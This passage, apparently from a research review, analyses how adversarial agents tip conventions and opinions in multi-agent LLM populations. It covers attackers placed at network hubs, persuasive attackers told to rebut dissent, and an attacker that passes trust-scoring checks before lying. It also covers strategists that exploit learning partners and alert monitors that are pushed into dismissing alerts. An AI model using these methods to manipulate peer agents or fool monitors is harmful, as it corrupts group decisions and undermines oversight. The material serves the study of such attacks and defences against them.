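Magistrali and Shani tested whether honest agents resist an attack better when they can see why their partners chose as they did, by adding the partner's one-sentence reason to each entry in memory. With three attackers among the twelve agents and the missing-line alert, dismissal rose from 26% to 47% when honest agents' reasons were hidden, and went from 43% to 41% when they were visible. Sharing reasons removed the effect of the attack, but it had already raised dismissal by 17 points before any attacker arrived.

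A stricter experiment separated these effects. The researchers copied each population after 15 rounds and continued it both with and without six attackers, for the alert with complete logs. They also included a condition in which random words of the same length replaced the honest reasons. The results, from six runs of each, were as follows:

| What honest agents passed on with their decisions | Dismissal without attackers | Dismissal with six attackers | Runs captured under attack |
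|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 56% | 70% | 6 of 6 |
| Genuine reasons | 62% | 65% | 6 of 6 |
| Random words | 37% | 51% | 1 of 6 |

Genuine reasons reduced the attackers' effect from 14 points to 3. But populations with genuine reasons were captured faster than those with random words in all six pairs of runs, and five of the six were captured even without attackers. Sharing reasons made the agents harder to influence but brought them closer to the bad outcome on their own, so someone who measured only the change caused by the attack would have considered it a success.

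In a two-run pilot, the researchers had agents base half of each decision on what they would have chosen alone. This prevented capture for sixty rounds but reduced the attackers' effect by only 1.6 points. Agents that ignored their peers altogether also avoided capture.

### What could explain the different answers

The experiments differ in what agents see, how much they remember, which model they run on and what they decide. A limited view weakens the second state. If agents with b = 2 see five randomly chosen opinions instead of everyone's, a 60% majority often looks like a minority in their sample, which flattens the collective response. Its steepest slope falls from 2 to about 1.3, and the largest bias at which a metastable state can exist falls from 0.27 to about 0.14. The bad state therefore still exists at h = 0.1. Flint and colleagues also found cases in which both conventions were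 stable among agents that remembered only five interactions, so a short memory cannot be the whole explanation.

The model is a stronger candidate. Llama 3.1 8B, which ran the monitors, was also one of the nine models that De Marzo and colleagues tested. On the gender question that left Gemma 3 27B stuck, Llama's populations moved back towards the favoured opinion from every starting point, even though each agent saw all the others. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed copies of the same Llama model on a square grid, showed each one its four neighbours' answers and asked it to choose yes or no. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and at the lowest temperature the measured response corresponds to b ≈ 1.4 and h ≈ 2 in the equation above. At that b, a second state can exist only if the bias h is below about 0.11. So this model's populations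 showed a single state in three quite different settings.

Larger models generally respond more steeply. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed large, medium and small models from one family in a naming game with meaningless labels, and gave each model's agents a different starting label. In all seven families, the population most often adopted the strongest model's label. In the three families with published sizes, larger models more strongly exaggerated whichever label was most common in their memory. A slope above one requires such exaggeration, so a population of stronger models may be more likely to remain in a bad state than the monitors were.

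Temperature may also matter. The monitors ran at 0.7 and the opinion experiments at 0.2. When Magistrali and Shani recalculated their curve for lower temperatures, the limit on its slope rose from 0.90 to 1.03 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 1.19 at 0.2. They did not run populations at those settings, and a limit above one permits a second state without guaranteeing one. Even at 0.7, the limit could be above one, since its uncertainty range is 0.78 to 1.02. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) applies the same tanh equation to debating models. Groups at low temperatures reached a biased consensus within one or two rounds, while groups at higher temperatures were less affected by their initial bias. By contrast, De Marzo and colleagues found almost no change in the response of two larger models between 0.1 and 0.5.

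The scoring rule probably does not explain the difference, because the monitors' prompt rewarded matching a partner, which should have made them conform more, not less, than agents with no reward for agreeing. The question the agents are deciding clearly matters, since Gemma 3 27B had a second state on one question and none on another. Group size may matter too, because chance can end a metastable state much sooner in a group of twelve than in a group of fifty. Recovery in a small group is therefore weak evidence that no second state exists.

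When agents see everyone's opinion, very large groups can fail to agree. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of noticing a slight majority in a long list, while agents still recognise a strong majority in a list of any length. If that is right, a group too large to reach agreement from an even split could still keep a bad convention that was already well established.

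The model and the decision look like the main causes, with temperature and the short memory contributing. Running Gemma 3 27B as the monitors, on a question where it has two stable states, would test this directly. Magistrali and Shani tried to extend their forecasts to models from the Qwen, Gemma and Phi families, but for almost every alert, those models either nearly always dismissed it or nearly never did, so there was no variation to use in measuring their response to peers.

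### Whether an apparent consensus is social at all

Copies of one model may agree because they influence one another or because they all had the same preference to begin with. If a shared preference sustains a good convention, the population should return to it once the attackers leave, but removing them will not help if the preference favours the bad convention.

*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) tests for this by starting groups at different average opinions, on a scale from 0 to 100, and comparing where they finish. If agents only average one another's views, a group that starts ten points higher also finishes ten points higher. If the model's preference decides the outcome, every group finishes at the same place. On debatable questions such as remote work, groups of four leading models averaged their views almost perfectly. On the claim that the Earth is flat, Claude Opus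 4.8 and GPT-5.5 moved their groups about 46 points towards rejecting the claim, DeepSeek V4 Pro about 18, and Gemini 3.5 Flash not at all.

Neither recovery experiment covered a group that only averages. Such a group has no particular level to return to and no second state to fall into. If attackers moved it by twenty points and then left, it would stay roughly there. Yang found that the agents that changed their minds most were anchored to their latest opinion and hardly at all to their original one, so little would draw them back.

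How an agent responds to one partner is a poor guide to how a group of such agents will behave. DeepSeek V4 Pro moved 43% of the way towards a single neighbour's number and Claude Opus 4.8 only 15%, yet in written discussions among six agents the Claude groups converged and the DeepSeek groups stayed divided. Across sixteen models, how far an agent moved when it faced a whole group's written arguments did predict the outcome. A neighbour's opinion had about the same effect as an impersonal number, so part of what looks like social pressure may be an ordinary response to evidence.

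In De Nobili's grids, the agents' shared preference outweighed their neighbours' influence in all three models tested. De Nobili concludes that agreement among many copies of a model is no better evidence than one copy giving the same answer many times. Agreement can also come from luck, as in the small naming-game groups described earlier. In Tanaka's *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), copies of GPT-4o had to agree on one of two labels, and the winning label varied from run to run among 8 agents but not among 800. A small group that has lost its convention to an attack may therefore settle on either option afterwards, whatever its members prefer.

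In some populations, the agents hardly influence one another. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that its members barely adapted to those they interacted with and reached no consensus. The slope described above is close to zero there, so a bad agent would have little effect and the population would have nothing to recover from.

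An attacker who can retrain the agents can change what they prefer. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, found that conversations between models quickly converge on a shared position, and that fine-tuning a model on strongly opinionated statements, including misinformation, shifts that position accordingly. Removing a bad agent would not restore a retrained population, because the remaining agents would return to the shifted position.

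## Network position and persuasive force

The critical masses given so far count all committed agents equally. But one agent can have the influence of many if it takes part in more interactions than the others, or if the others give more weight to what it tells them.

### Committed agents at the hubs

Passaro and colleagues put committed agents at chosen places in networks of 10,000, where the other agents followed probability tables taken from four language models. In the most uneven network, agents have between 4 and about 100 links, with an average of 8.6. Half of them have only four or five, while the best-connected 2.5%, the hubs, have 55 on average. In a second network the links are spread almost evenly. The median critical masses over all models and word pairs were:

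| Position of the committed agents | Most uneven network | Nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected places | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random places | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected places | 34.9% | 15.4% |

In the uneven network, an attacker who can pick the hubs typically needs about 260 of the 10,000 agents. An attacker limited to random positions needs 1,600, and one limited to the edge of the network needs 3,500.

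Most of this difference comes from how often the agents interact. At each step the simulation picks a random link and the agents at its two ends play, so a hub plays about 12.6 times as often as an agent with four or five links. The outcome therefore depends mostly on the share of all link ends that the committed agents hold. The best-connected 2.6% of agents hold about 16% of link ends, a random 16% hold 16%, and the least-connected 35% hold about 17%. In the nearly even network, all three medians are about 13% of link ends.

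The match is weaker for single word pairs. With QwQ-32B and the words "wife" and "husband", the three critical masses in the easier direction were 7%, 22% and 39%, which correspond to about 29%, 22% and 19% of the link ends. Attacking hubs still took the fewest agents, but the advantage was smaller than expected from their number of links. The advantage also depends on how interactions start. If every agent started equally many interactions, each with a random neighbour, a typical hub would play only about five times as often as a poorly connected agent.

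Even the largest hub in this network, with 100 links, has only about as much influence as twelve average agents, in a population of 10,000. The extreme case is a star, in which every other agent is linked only to one central agent, so the central agent takes part in every interaction. Many systems of language-model agents have this shape, with a central orchestrator that hands out tasks and collects the results.

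### When position matters little

Passaro and colleagues could not detect a difference between hubs and other positions for the most fragile conventions, the weak words in six of Llama 3.1's pairs. Overturning these conventions took 32 or fewer agents out of 10,000, which was below the resolution of their search.

For two other word pairs, Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their starting convention without any committed agents. Full agreement on "short" rather than "tall" collapsed on every network. Agreement on "her" rather than "his" held when every agent could meet every other, but collapsed on all three sparser networks. A critical mass of zero in these cases therefore does not measure an attacker's power.

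Three of QwQ-32B's conventions, including one for the pair "young" and "old", survived until at least 95% of the agents were committed to the rival word. Even when the committed agents were at the hubs of the uneven network, about 98% were needed. In the opposite direction, less than 0.1% of the agents were enough at the hubs. When a model prefers one word this strongly, the preference decides the outcome, and placing committed agents at the hubs adds little.

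The shape of the network matters even when the committed agents sit at random places. These are some of the medians for a fully connected population and for a network in which everyone has exactly four neighbours:

| Model and convention under attack | Fully connected | Four neighbours each |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, strong word | 28.8% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4o, weak word | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| QwQ-32B, weak word | 23.0% | 7.0% |
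| QwQ-32B, strong word | 43.5% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1, strong word | 23.7% | 30.7% |

The first three rows show the usual pattern, in which sparse networks are easier to tip, probably because committed agents cluster by chance. If 13% of the agents are committed, about one agent in twelve has at least two of them among its four neighbours, and such agents can switch long before the rest of the population has seen much of the new word. The last two rows are exceptions. QwQ-32B's strong words showed no consistent trend across the networks, and Llama 3.1's were hardest to overturn in the sparsest one. A test in which every agent can meet every other therefore tends to overstate how safe a population is, but it can also understate it.

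Rearranging the links between agents can change the convention even without a bad agent. In fully connected populations of 10,000, GPT-4o agents always settled on "she" over "he", but with four neighbours each they settled on "he" in 95% of runs. Llama 3.1 agents never agreed on "young" or "old" when fully connected, but always agreed when they had four fixed neighbours. When the simulation reshuffled their neighbours before every interaction, they again failed to agree.

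### A model of persuasion

Agents in the naming game exchange single words. When agents exchange arguments, some may move their peers much more than others do. The usual way to describe this is a model that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each agent's new opinion is a mixture of three things: the prior belief it held before the discussion, its own last opinion, and a weighted average of its peers' opinions:

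new opinion = g × prior belief + (1 − g) × [r × own last opinion + (1 − r) × weighted average of peers]

Here g is the agent's stubbornness, meaning its attachment to its prior belief, so an adversary with g = 1 never changes its opinion. The parameter r is how much of its last opinion the agent retains, and the weights it gives its peers add up to one.

Suppose n ordinary agents all start with opinion 0, and one immovable adversary holds opinion 1. Everyone hears everyone, the ordinary agents retain nothing of their last opinion (r = 0), and each gives equal weight to its n peers, who are the n − 1 other ordinary agents and the adversary. If the ordinary agents have reached opinion b, the next one is

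(1 − g) × [(n − 1)b + 1]/n.

The discussion stops moving when this equals b. Solving for b gives

b = (1 − g)/(1 + g(n − 1)).

This is how far the ordinary agents end up on the way to the adversary's view:

| Ordinary agents | g = 0 | g = 0.05 | g = 0.1 | g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 79% | 64% | 32% |
| 20 | 100% | 49% | 31% | 10% |
| 100 | 100% | 16% | 8% | 2% |

If the ordinary agents have no stubbornness, one adversary can convert a group of any size because nothing pulls them back, though a large group may take a long time. With n ordinary agents, the remaining distance to the adversary's view shrinks by a fraction 1/n each round, so after ten rounds five agents have gone 89% of the way and twenty have gone only 40%. With even a little stubbornness, each agent's prior belief pulls against the adversary, and larger groups are better protected.

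They protect it only because each new agent takes some attention away from the adversary. If w is the weight that each ordinary agent gives the adversary, the result becomes

b = (1 − g)w/(g + (1 − g)w),

and the size of the group no longer appears in it. An adversary that holds 20% of everyone's attention moves agents with g = 0.1 by 64%, whether there are five of them or five thousand. In a group of twenty, where an equal share of attention would be 5%, such an adversary counts for four. In this model, then, persuasive force is the weight w that an agent obtains from its peers.

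Position enters through the same weights. With equal weights among the peers each agent can hear, and g = 0.1, the ordinary agents on average end up this far along:

| Position of the adversary | 5 ordinary agents | 20 ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 90% | 90% |
| Fully connected group | 64% | 31% |
| Edge of a star | 47% | 18% |

In a star network, the outer agents hear only the central agent. If that agent is the adversary, adding more outer agents doesn't reduce its influence on each of them.

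### One attacker in a group of language models

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, tested how well this model describes real discussions. They used six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B, in groups of four, six or eight agents, each with one attacker. The agents answered 100 commonsense questions and 100 questions about which software tool suits a request, all with five options. Over ten rounds, they exchanged arguments and reported how probable they thought each option was. The attacker received a randomly chosen wrong answer and instructions to present it as its own view and rebut anyone who disagreed.

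The researchers fitted the equation to the reported probabilities afterwards; the agents did not compute it. It explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in those probabilities, depending on the model and the type of question. When the researchers fitted it only to the rounds up to the seventh and used it to predict the last three, it explained 77% to 97% of the variation. This second test is less demanding than it sounds, because such discussions usually settle in fewer than ten rounds and little may be left to predict.

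Abedini and colleagues took the questions that all the ordinary agents answered correctly without an attacker, then counted how many agents began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one when an attacker was present. In groups of six, averaged over all models, an attacker at the centre of a star converted 65% of them, one in a fully connected group 33%, and one at the edge of a star 24%. For the same three positions, the worked example with g = 0.35 gives 65%, 27% and 14%. The numbers need not match, because the experiment measures the share of agents who change their answer and the worked example measures how far an opinion moves, but in both the positions fall in the same order and the centre has a large advantage.

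The paper also derives when the adversary's view makes up more than half of the group's final average. In a large star with the adversary at its centre, this happens if the ordinary agents give their peers more weight than their own prior beliefs. In a large fully connected group whose agents retain nothing of their last opinion, the weight w must exceed g/(1 − g), so an adversary with 5% of the attention (w = 0.05) contributes more than half only if g is below about 0.048.

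Increasing the group from four to eight agents generally lowered the attacker's success, as the model predicts, though the drop was smallest when the attacker was at the centre of the network. Prompts that made the ordinary agents more stubborn and more persuasive also helped, except with Ministral 3 14B, the smallest model, which remained highly vulnerable. But stubborn agents also ignore good corrections and may never agree with one another.

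*When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) reports that one persuasive adversary lowered the accuracy of debating groups by 10% to 40%, and that adding agents or rounds did not reliably help. This seems to contradict the finding on group size, but the two results are consistent if the adversary's arguments secure it a fixed share of attention, because group size then drops out of the formula. The paper also reports that retrieving documents, or selecting the best of several drafts, can strengthen such an attack by making flawed arguments look more credible.

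### Who becomes influential

Attackers are stubborn because of their instructions, but ordinary agents also differ in influence. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) fitted the same model to groups of five agents without an attacker and calculated how much each agent's prior belief contributed to the final answer. The contributions varied from question to question, and usually one or a few agents dominated.

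Confidence was the best predictor of which agent dominated, especially when measured relative to the next most confident agent. An agent counted as confident if its first reported probabilities were concentrated on few options. The influential agents were also stubborn. A classifier that used confidence together with measures such as the agent's accuracy, assigned role and initial agreement with the group correctly identified whether an agent was the most influential about 90% of the time. That is a modest gain, since answering "no" for every agent in a group of five would be right 80% of the time.

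Deferring to confident agents is useful when confidence goes with being right, as it tended to in these experiments. Bause and colleagues describe a case in which one confident agent persuaded a mistaken majority to accept the correct answer. But an attacker can imitate signals of confidence. In the experiments with attackers, the attacking agent was most persuasive when it was told never to use words such as "maybe" and to push harder whenever a peer disagreed.

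Inaccurate agents can also persuade others when there is no attacker. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models discussed photographs of plants. Grok 4.20 changed its own verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate, yet Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning 324 times as the reason it changed its verdict. GPT-4.1 persuaded Qwen-VL 882 times but was persuaded by it only 145 times. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports similarly lopsided influence in groups that mix several models. Llama 3.3 largely kept its extreme starting opinion, while Qwen2.5 moved towards the opinions of almost all the other agents.

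Persuasion can also push an agent away from the persuader's view. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) measures this "backfiring" as well as influence between pairs of models, and finds a great deal of backfiring in some pairs. The Friedkin–Johnsen model cannot represent this, because its weights are never negative and so an agent can only move towards its peers.

### What holds the agents in place

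In the worked example, the outcome depends on g, the pull of each agent's own prior belief. Two of the 2026 studies suggest that this pull is weak. The groups that Bause and colleagues studied almost always reached consensus, which the model allows only when g is at or near zero. A single immovable agent would then eventually convert all the others.

In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) found that agents were pulled towards an opinion that all copies of a model share on a topic. They simulated networks of 30 agents running on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3, which posted arguments about climate change, vaccines or gun control. Adding the shared opinion to the usual equation as an anchor reduced the error in predicting the average opinion by up to 88%. The weight on an agent's own starting opinion never exceeded 0.04, and removing it made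 almost no difference.

The earlier good fit is consistent with this because those experiments used questions that every ordinary agent gets right alone. On such questions, an agent's own prior belief and the model's shared leaning favor the same answer, so it was hard to distinguish between the two from the results.

A leaning that all the agents share protects the group against an attacker pushing the other way. In all nine combinations of model and topic, the fitted weight on neighbours was smaller than the weight on the shared leaning. By these figures, even an adversary at the centre of a star network would move the others less than half-way to its view. For Llama 3.1 on gun control, it would move them about 1% of the way. But if a group's good position goes against its model's leaning, the group has no such protection and will drift away from that position even without an adversary.

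These figures probably understate social influence in other settings, because training likely gave the models firm positions on these topics and the prompts kept reminding each agent of its assigned stance. Probine and colleagues warn that the balance between an agent's own leaning and social influence may depend on that choice.

Agents that aren't anchored to their prior beliefs can go wrong without any attacker, because each model slightly distorts opinions when it writes or reads them. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), groups that only averaged one another's views compounded these distortions into a confident but wrong consensus. When the researchers anchored each agent to its prior belief, the opinions of groups of the same models moved little.

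### Adjusting trust

Since making agents stubborn also stops them from learning from one another, Abedini and colleagues tried to make agents give less weight to the attacker alone. Under their defence, a central owner of the system occasionally asks questions whose answers it knows and scores each agent's first reply, before its peers can influence it. The owner attaches a trust score to every message, and the prompt tells recipients to follow the option with the most trust behind it, even when a simple majority favours another.

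They tested three versions. In the first, ten warm-up questions set the scores, which then stay fixed. In the second, all agents start with equal trust and the owner updates it on a random fifth of the questions. The third combines the warm-up with the random updates. They also tried an attacker that knows which questions belong to the warm-up and answers those correctly. The table gives the share of ordinary agents converted to a wrong answer:

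| Attacker and defence | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong, no defence | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Always wrong, random updates | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Always wrong, warm-up | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Earns trust first, warm-up | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Earns trust first, warm-up and updates | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

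The warm-up works very well against an attacker that is wrong from the start, but it is much worse than no defence against one that earns trust first, because the prompt then contains an instruction for the other agents to believe the attacker. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share of converted agents rises from 9% to 95%.

The paper's figures only partly support its conclusion that continued updates restore security. Against the patient attacker, which knows when it is being tested, two of the five models do better with the combined defence than with no defence, and three do worse. The average is about 22% with or without the defence. Against a crude attacker, the defence gives a large gain. The researchers call the patient attacker a worst case, since a real attacker might not recognise the warm-up.

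The defence has other drawbacks. It needs test questions that have known answers and resemble the real questions, and an attacker that lies only about the few decisions it cares about would still score well. It also needs an owner who sees every first answer and sets every weight. That owner has more power over the group than any hub, so an intruder who took over the owner's role could steer the group without persuading any of the agents.

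### Whether a changed opinion is a changed convention

An agent follows a convention because it expects the others to follow it. The agents in these debates gained nothing by agreeing, and each question had a right answer regardless of what they thought. An attacker that wins such a debate spoils the answer to one question, and nothing carries over to the next.

The same difference appears in the mathematics. A convention can outlast an attack only if there is a second stable state, which requires the agents' response to others to have a slope above one somewhere. In the worked example, when the whole group's opinion rises by one point, each agent's next opinion rises by 1 − g points, so the slope is never above one. Bause and colleagues state the general result that the model has exactly one equilibrium, fixed by the agents' prior beliefs and the weights, as long as those beliefs keep some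 influence on the group. If the adversary leaves, the ordinary agents return to where they began, covering a tenth of the remaining distance in each round when g = 0.1. With g = 0 they stay wherever they are, but only because all opinions are equally stable.

Real agents may respond more steeply than this. Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, let 50 copies of Llama 3.2 discuss four topics for ten rounds on a scale from −2 to 2, with up to ten of them fixed at 2. On the regulation of AI safety, where the model had almost no leaning of its own, the others moved as follows:

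| Fixed agents among the 50 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average movement of the others | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 1.20 | 1.46 | 1.49 |

Berjawi and colleagues conclude that discussion in language amplifies the influence of a minority, because a Friedkin–Johnsen simulation with the same ten fixed agents moved by only 0.47. But they assumed g = 0.5 for the simulation rather than fitting it to the data. With g at about 0.05, the equation also gives 1.49 for ten fixed agents, but it gives 0.53 for two, which is twice the measured movement. The agents seem to have ignored a very small minority and readily followed a somewhat larger one, which is closer to the S-shaped response that can support two stable states. The rules of the experiment may have contributed, since agents could move only in whole steps and a weak push may not have been enough to cause one.

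On the other three topics, the agents drifted towards the fixed agents' side by 0.66 to 0.78 even when there were no fixed agents, so the movement on those topics mixes persuasion with the model's own leaning. The agents also came to word their arguments like the fixed agents, even where their stated opinions had moved only moderately, so the messages alone would have made the group look more united than it was.

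Persuasion can still start a change of convention if the agents also have a reason to match one another. Suppose one of the twelve alert monitors argues for dismissing every doubtful alert, and each of the other eleven dismisses with a probability equal to its opinion. With g = 0.1, if they give that monitor's arguments no more weight than anyone else's, their probability of dismissing a doubtful alert ends at 45%. When that monitor leaves, the others still escalate most doubtful alerts, and escalating remains the better reply under the scoring rule.

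If the monitors give the bad monitor's arguments twice the weight of a colleague's, they end at 60%. Dismissing is then the better reply, even after the bad monitor has gone. Their opinions alone would fall back below one half within two rounds. But if the monitors start to follow their scores before then, the reward for matching will keep them in the new convention without further argument.

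## Agents that deliberately steer how others learn

A committed agent repeats one action whatever happens. A more capable adversary, called a strategist here, knows that its partners are learning and chooses each action to influence what they learn. How quickly it can change a partner's behaviour depends on how much that partner remembers.

Suppose a strategist plays the basic game with one learner, and a = 0.5. The learner then plays y when more than 60% of the rounds it remembers were y. If it remembers every round and has seen 100 rounds of x, it needs more than 150 rounds of y to switch. If it remembers only the last five rounds, it needs four.

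A short memory also makes the damage easy to undo. Once the five-round learner remembers only y, three rounds of x bring it back. The learner with the full history would return after one round of x if the strategist stopped at 151 rounds of y, but would need 567 rounds of x if the strategist went on to 1,000. Long attacks are therefore harder to undo than short ones only in learners with long memories. This fits Magistrali and Shani's finding that their monitors, which remembered five interactions, recovered about equally well from short and long attacks.

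The strategist earns nothing in each round in which it plays y against x, and once the learner has switched, it earns 1 a round instead of 1.5. An agent that cared only about its payoffs in this game would not steer the learner this way, so the strategist must be malicious or have some interest outside the game. In other games, self-interest alone can motivate an agent to steer a learner.

### Learners without regret

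Much of the theory concerns no-regret learners. A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, against the same moves by its partner. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks to zero as the game goes on. Many standard algorithms have this property, and many of those are also mean-based, meaning they rarely play an action that would have earned much less in total over the past rounds than another action.

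The natural benchmark for a strategist is its Stackelberg value. This is the most it can earn by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a random mix of actions, and letting its partner choose the best reply. In the basic game this value is 1 + a, which the strategist gets by committing to x.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that under mild assumptions a strategist can earn almost its Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. It cannot earn more in the long run if the learner has only two actions, or if one player's gain is always the other's loss. With three actions it sometimes can, as one of their examples shows. In each cell, the strategist's payoff comes first, and 0.01 stands for a small positive number:

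| Strategist plays | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The strategist's Stackelberg value is zero. It wants to play Bottom against Right, but if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle. If it commits to Bottom less often, it gains nothing on average from Right.

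Suppose the strategist plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that always picks the action with the highest total so far. After the first half, the totals are 5 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. Each round of Bottom then subtracts 1 from Left's total and adds 1 to Middle's. Left falls behind Right within six rounds, but Middle takes all 500 to catch up. The learner therefore plays Right for nearly the whole second half, and the strategist earns almost 1,000.

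The learner ends with a total near zero and has almost no regret, because no single action would have earned it more than zero over the 1,000 rounds. But it would have earned nearly 500 more by playing Middle every time it played Right. Algorithms with no *swap regret* avoid such mistakes. For each action, they do as well as if they had played the best replacement in every round where they chose that action. Deng and colleagues proved that a strategist cannot beat its Stackelberg value against these algorithms.

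The plan exploits the learner's long memory. A learner that remembered only five rounds would switch to Middle after three rounds of Bottom, and the plan would fail. Designers who lengthen an agent's memory to make it harder to tip may therefore make it easier to exploit in other ways.

Finding the best plan can be very hard, even when the strategist knows exactly how a mean-based learner updates. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that in this case, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a sequence of actions whose payoff per round is within a certain fixed amount of the best possible. This is weak protection against an attacker, who needs only a plan that works. The proof also uses games whose number of actions grows with the number of rounds, whereas the game above has two actions for one player and three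 for the other.

### Steering by payments

Steering is easier for someone who can pay the learners. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator who watches all the players and wants to move them to a chosen equilibrium. The mediator offers each player a small bonus for the target action, plus compensation whenever the others don't play their target actions. Each player then earns the most from the target action whatever the others do, and the mediator owes compensation only until everyone has switched.

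The mediator can sometimes do this while paying very little. In one example, two learners with five-round memories both play x in the basic game with a = 0.5. The mediator offers each of them 1.51 for playing y against x, and 0.01 for playing y against y. Each learner expects its partner to play x, so it expects 1.51 from y and 1.5 from x. Both switch in the same round, so the mediator owes each only 0.01. After four such rounds, y is the best reply even without payments. The mediator has paid a total of 0.08 to move the pair to a convention in which each earns 0.5 less per round.

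Other no-regret learners are less predictable than these two, and Zhang and colleagues proved that no fixed total budget works against all of them. Some could take the money whenever an offer was large enough to break the old equilibrium, then return to that equilibrium afterwards. But the average payment per round can shrink to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. In games where everyone moves once, at the same time, their upper bounds on the average payment and the remaining distance from the target both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4). With sixteen times as many rounds, the bound on the average payment halves and the bound on the total grows eightfold.

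The theorem holds for any equilibrium, good or bad, in which players do not randomise. In a stag hunt that Zhang and colleagues plotted, learners from three of four starting points ended at the worse equilibrium, but vanishing payments led them to the better one instead. In the example above, an offer of 1.01 for playing x against y would restore the better convention in three rounds, at a cost of 0.06.

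Such a mediator has far more access than one bad agent among equals. It sees every action and can make a credible offer to every player. A platform operator could have this much access, as could an intruder who controls the rewards the agents learn from.

### Opponent shaping

Strategists can also learn how to steer other agents' learning. Research on this, called opponent shaping, began with Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), a method that Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. An ordinary learner adjusts its behaviour to raise its payoff, treating its partner's behaviour as fixed. Before adjusting, a LOLA learner predicts its partner's next learning step and takes into account how its own behaviour affects that step.

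In a stag hunt where two stag hunters get 1.8 each, a lone one gets 0 and a hare hunter always gets 1, suppose that one agent hunts stag with probability p and its partner with probability q. The agent's average payoff is

v = 1.8pq + 1 − p.

An ordinary learner follows the slope of v with respect to p, which is 1.8q − 1. If both agents hunt stag half the time, the slope is −0.1, so the learner moves towards hare. A LOLA learner also expects its partner to change q by η(1.8p − 1), where η is the partner's learning rate. Substituting the new q into v adds 1.8η(3.6p − 1) to the slope. With η = 0.1, the extra term is 0.144, so the slope becomes 0.044 and the LOLA learner moves towards stag.

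In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners kept defecting, but LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that this surprised the researchers. However, LOLA requires knowledge of how its partner learns and looks only one learning step ahead. M-FOS, a 2022 successor, learned from experience how its behaviour affected its partner over many updates.

The newest methods need even less information. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained rule called DUOS that, after training, uses only the moves and its own payoffs. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, DUOS and an ordinary learner each began by cooperating in about half the rounds. After 50 matches, the learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%.

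Lee and colleagues then replayed the games with DUOS using its final strategy from the start. The learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so the cooperation in the original games had depended on DUOS changing its behaviour gradually.

An agent can be skilled at shaping how others learn without being good for a convention. Two copies of DUOS cooperated almost completely by the end of their matches. But when the researchers moved the rule trained on the prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, it came only fifth in the tournament despite earning more than every partner it met. In that game, an agent can earn more than its partner only by hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, which gives up the higher payoff from hunting stag together.

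Other researchers try to shape a partner's beliefs instead of its learned parameters. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) improved behaviour in simple games this way, but its results in games with hidden roles depended heavily on technical settings.

### Language models as strategists and targets

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, ran the first test with language models. They paired two copies of the small model Gemma 2 2B and retrained one of them, the ordinary learner, after every 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after its partner had been retrained five times, so its training rewarded it for the effects of its moves on its partner's learning. The average payoffs per round after training were:

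| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cut its own cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while to keep the partner cooperating, and then reduced it further. The partner ended up worse off than if both had defected.

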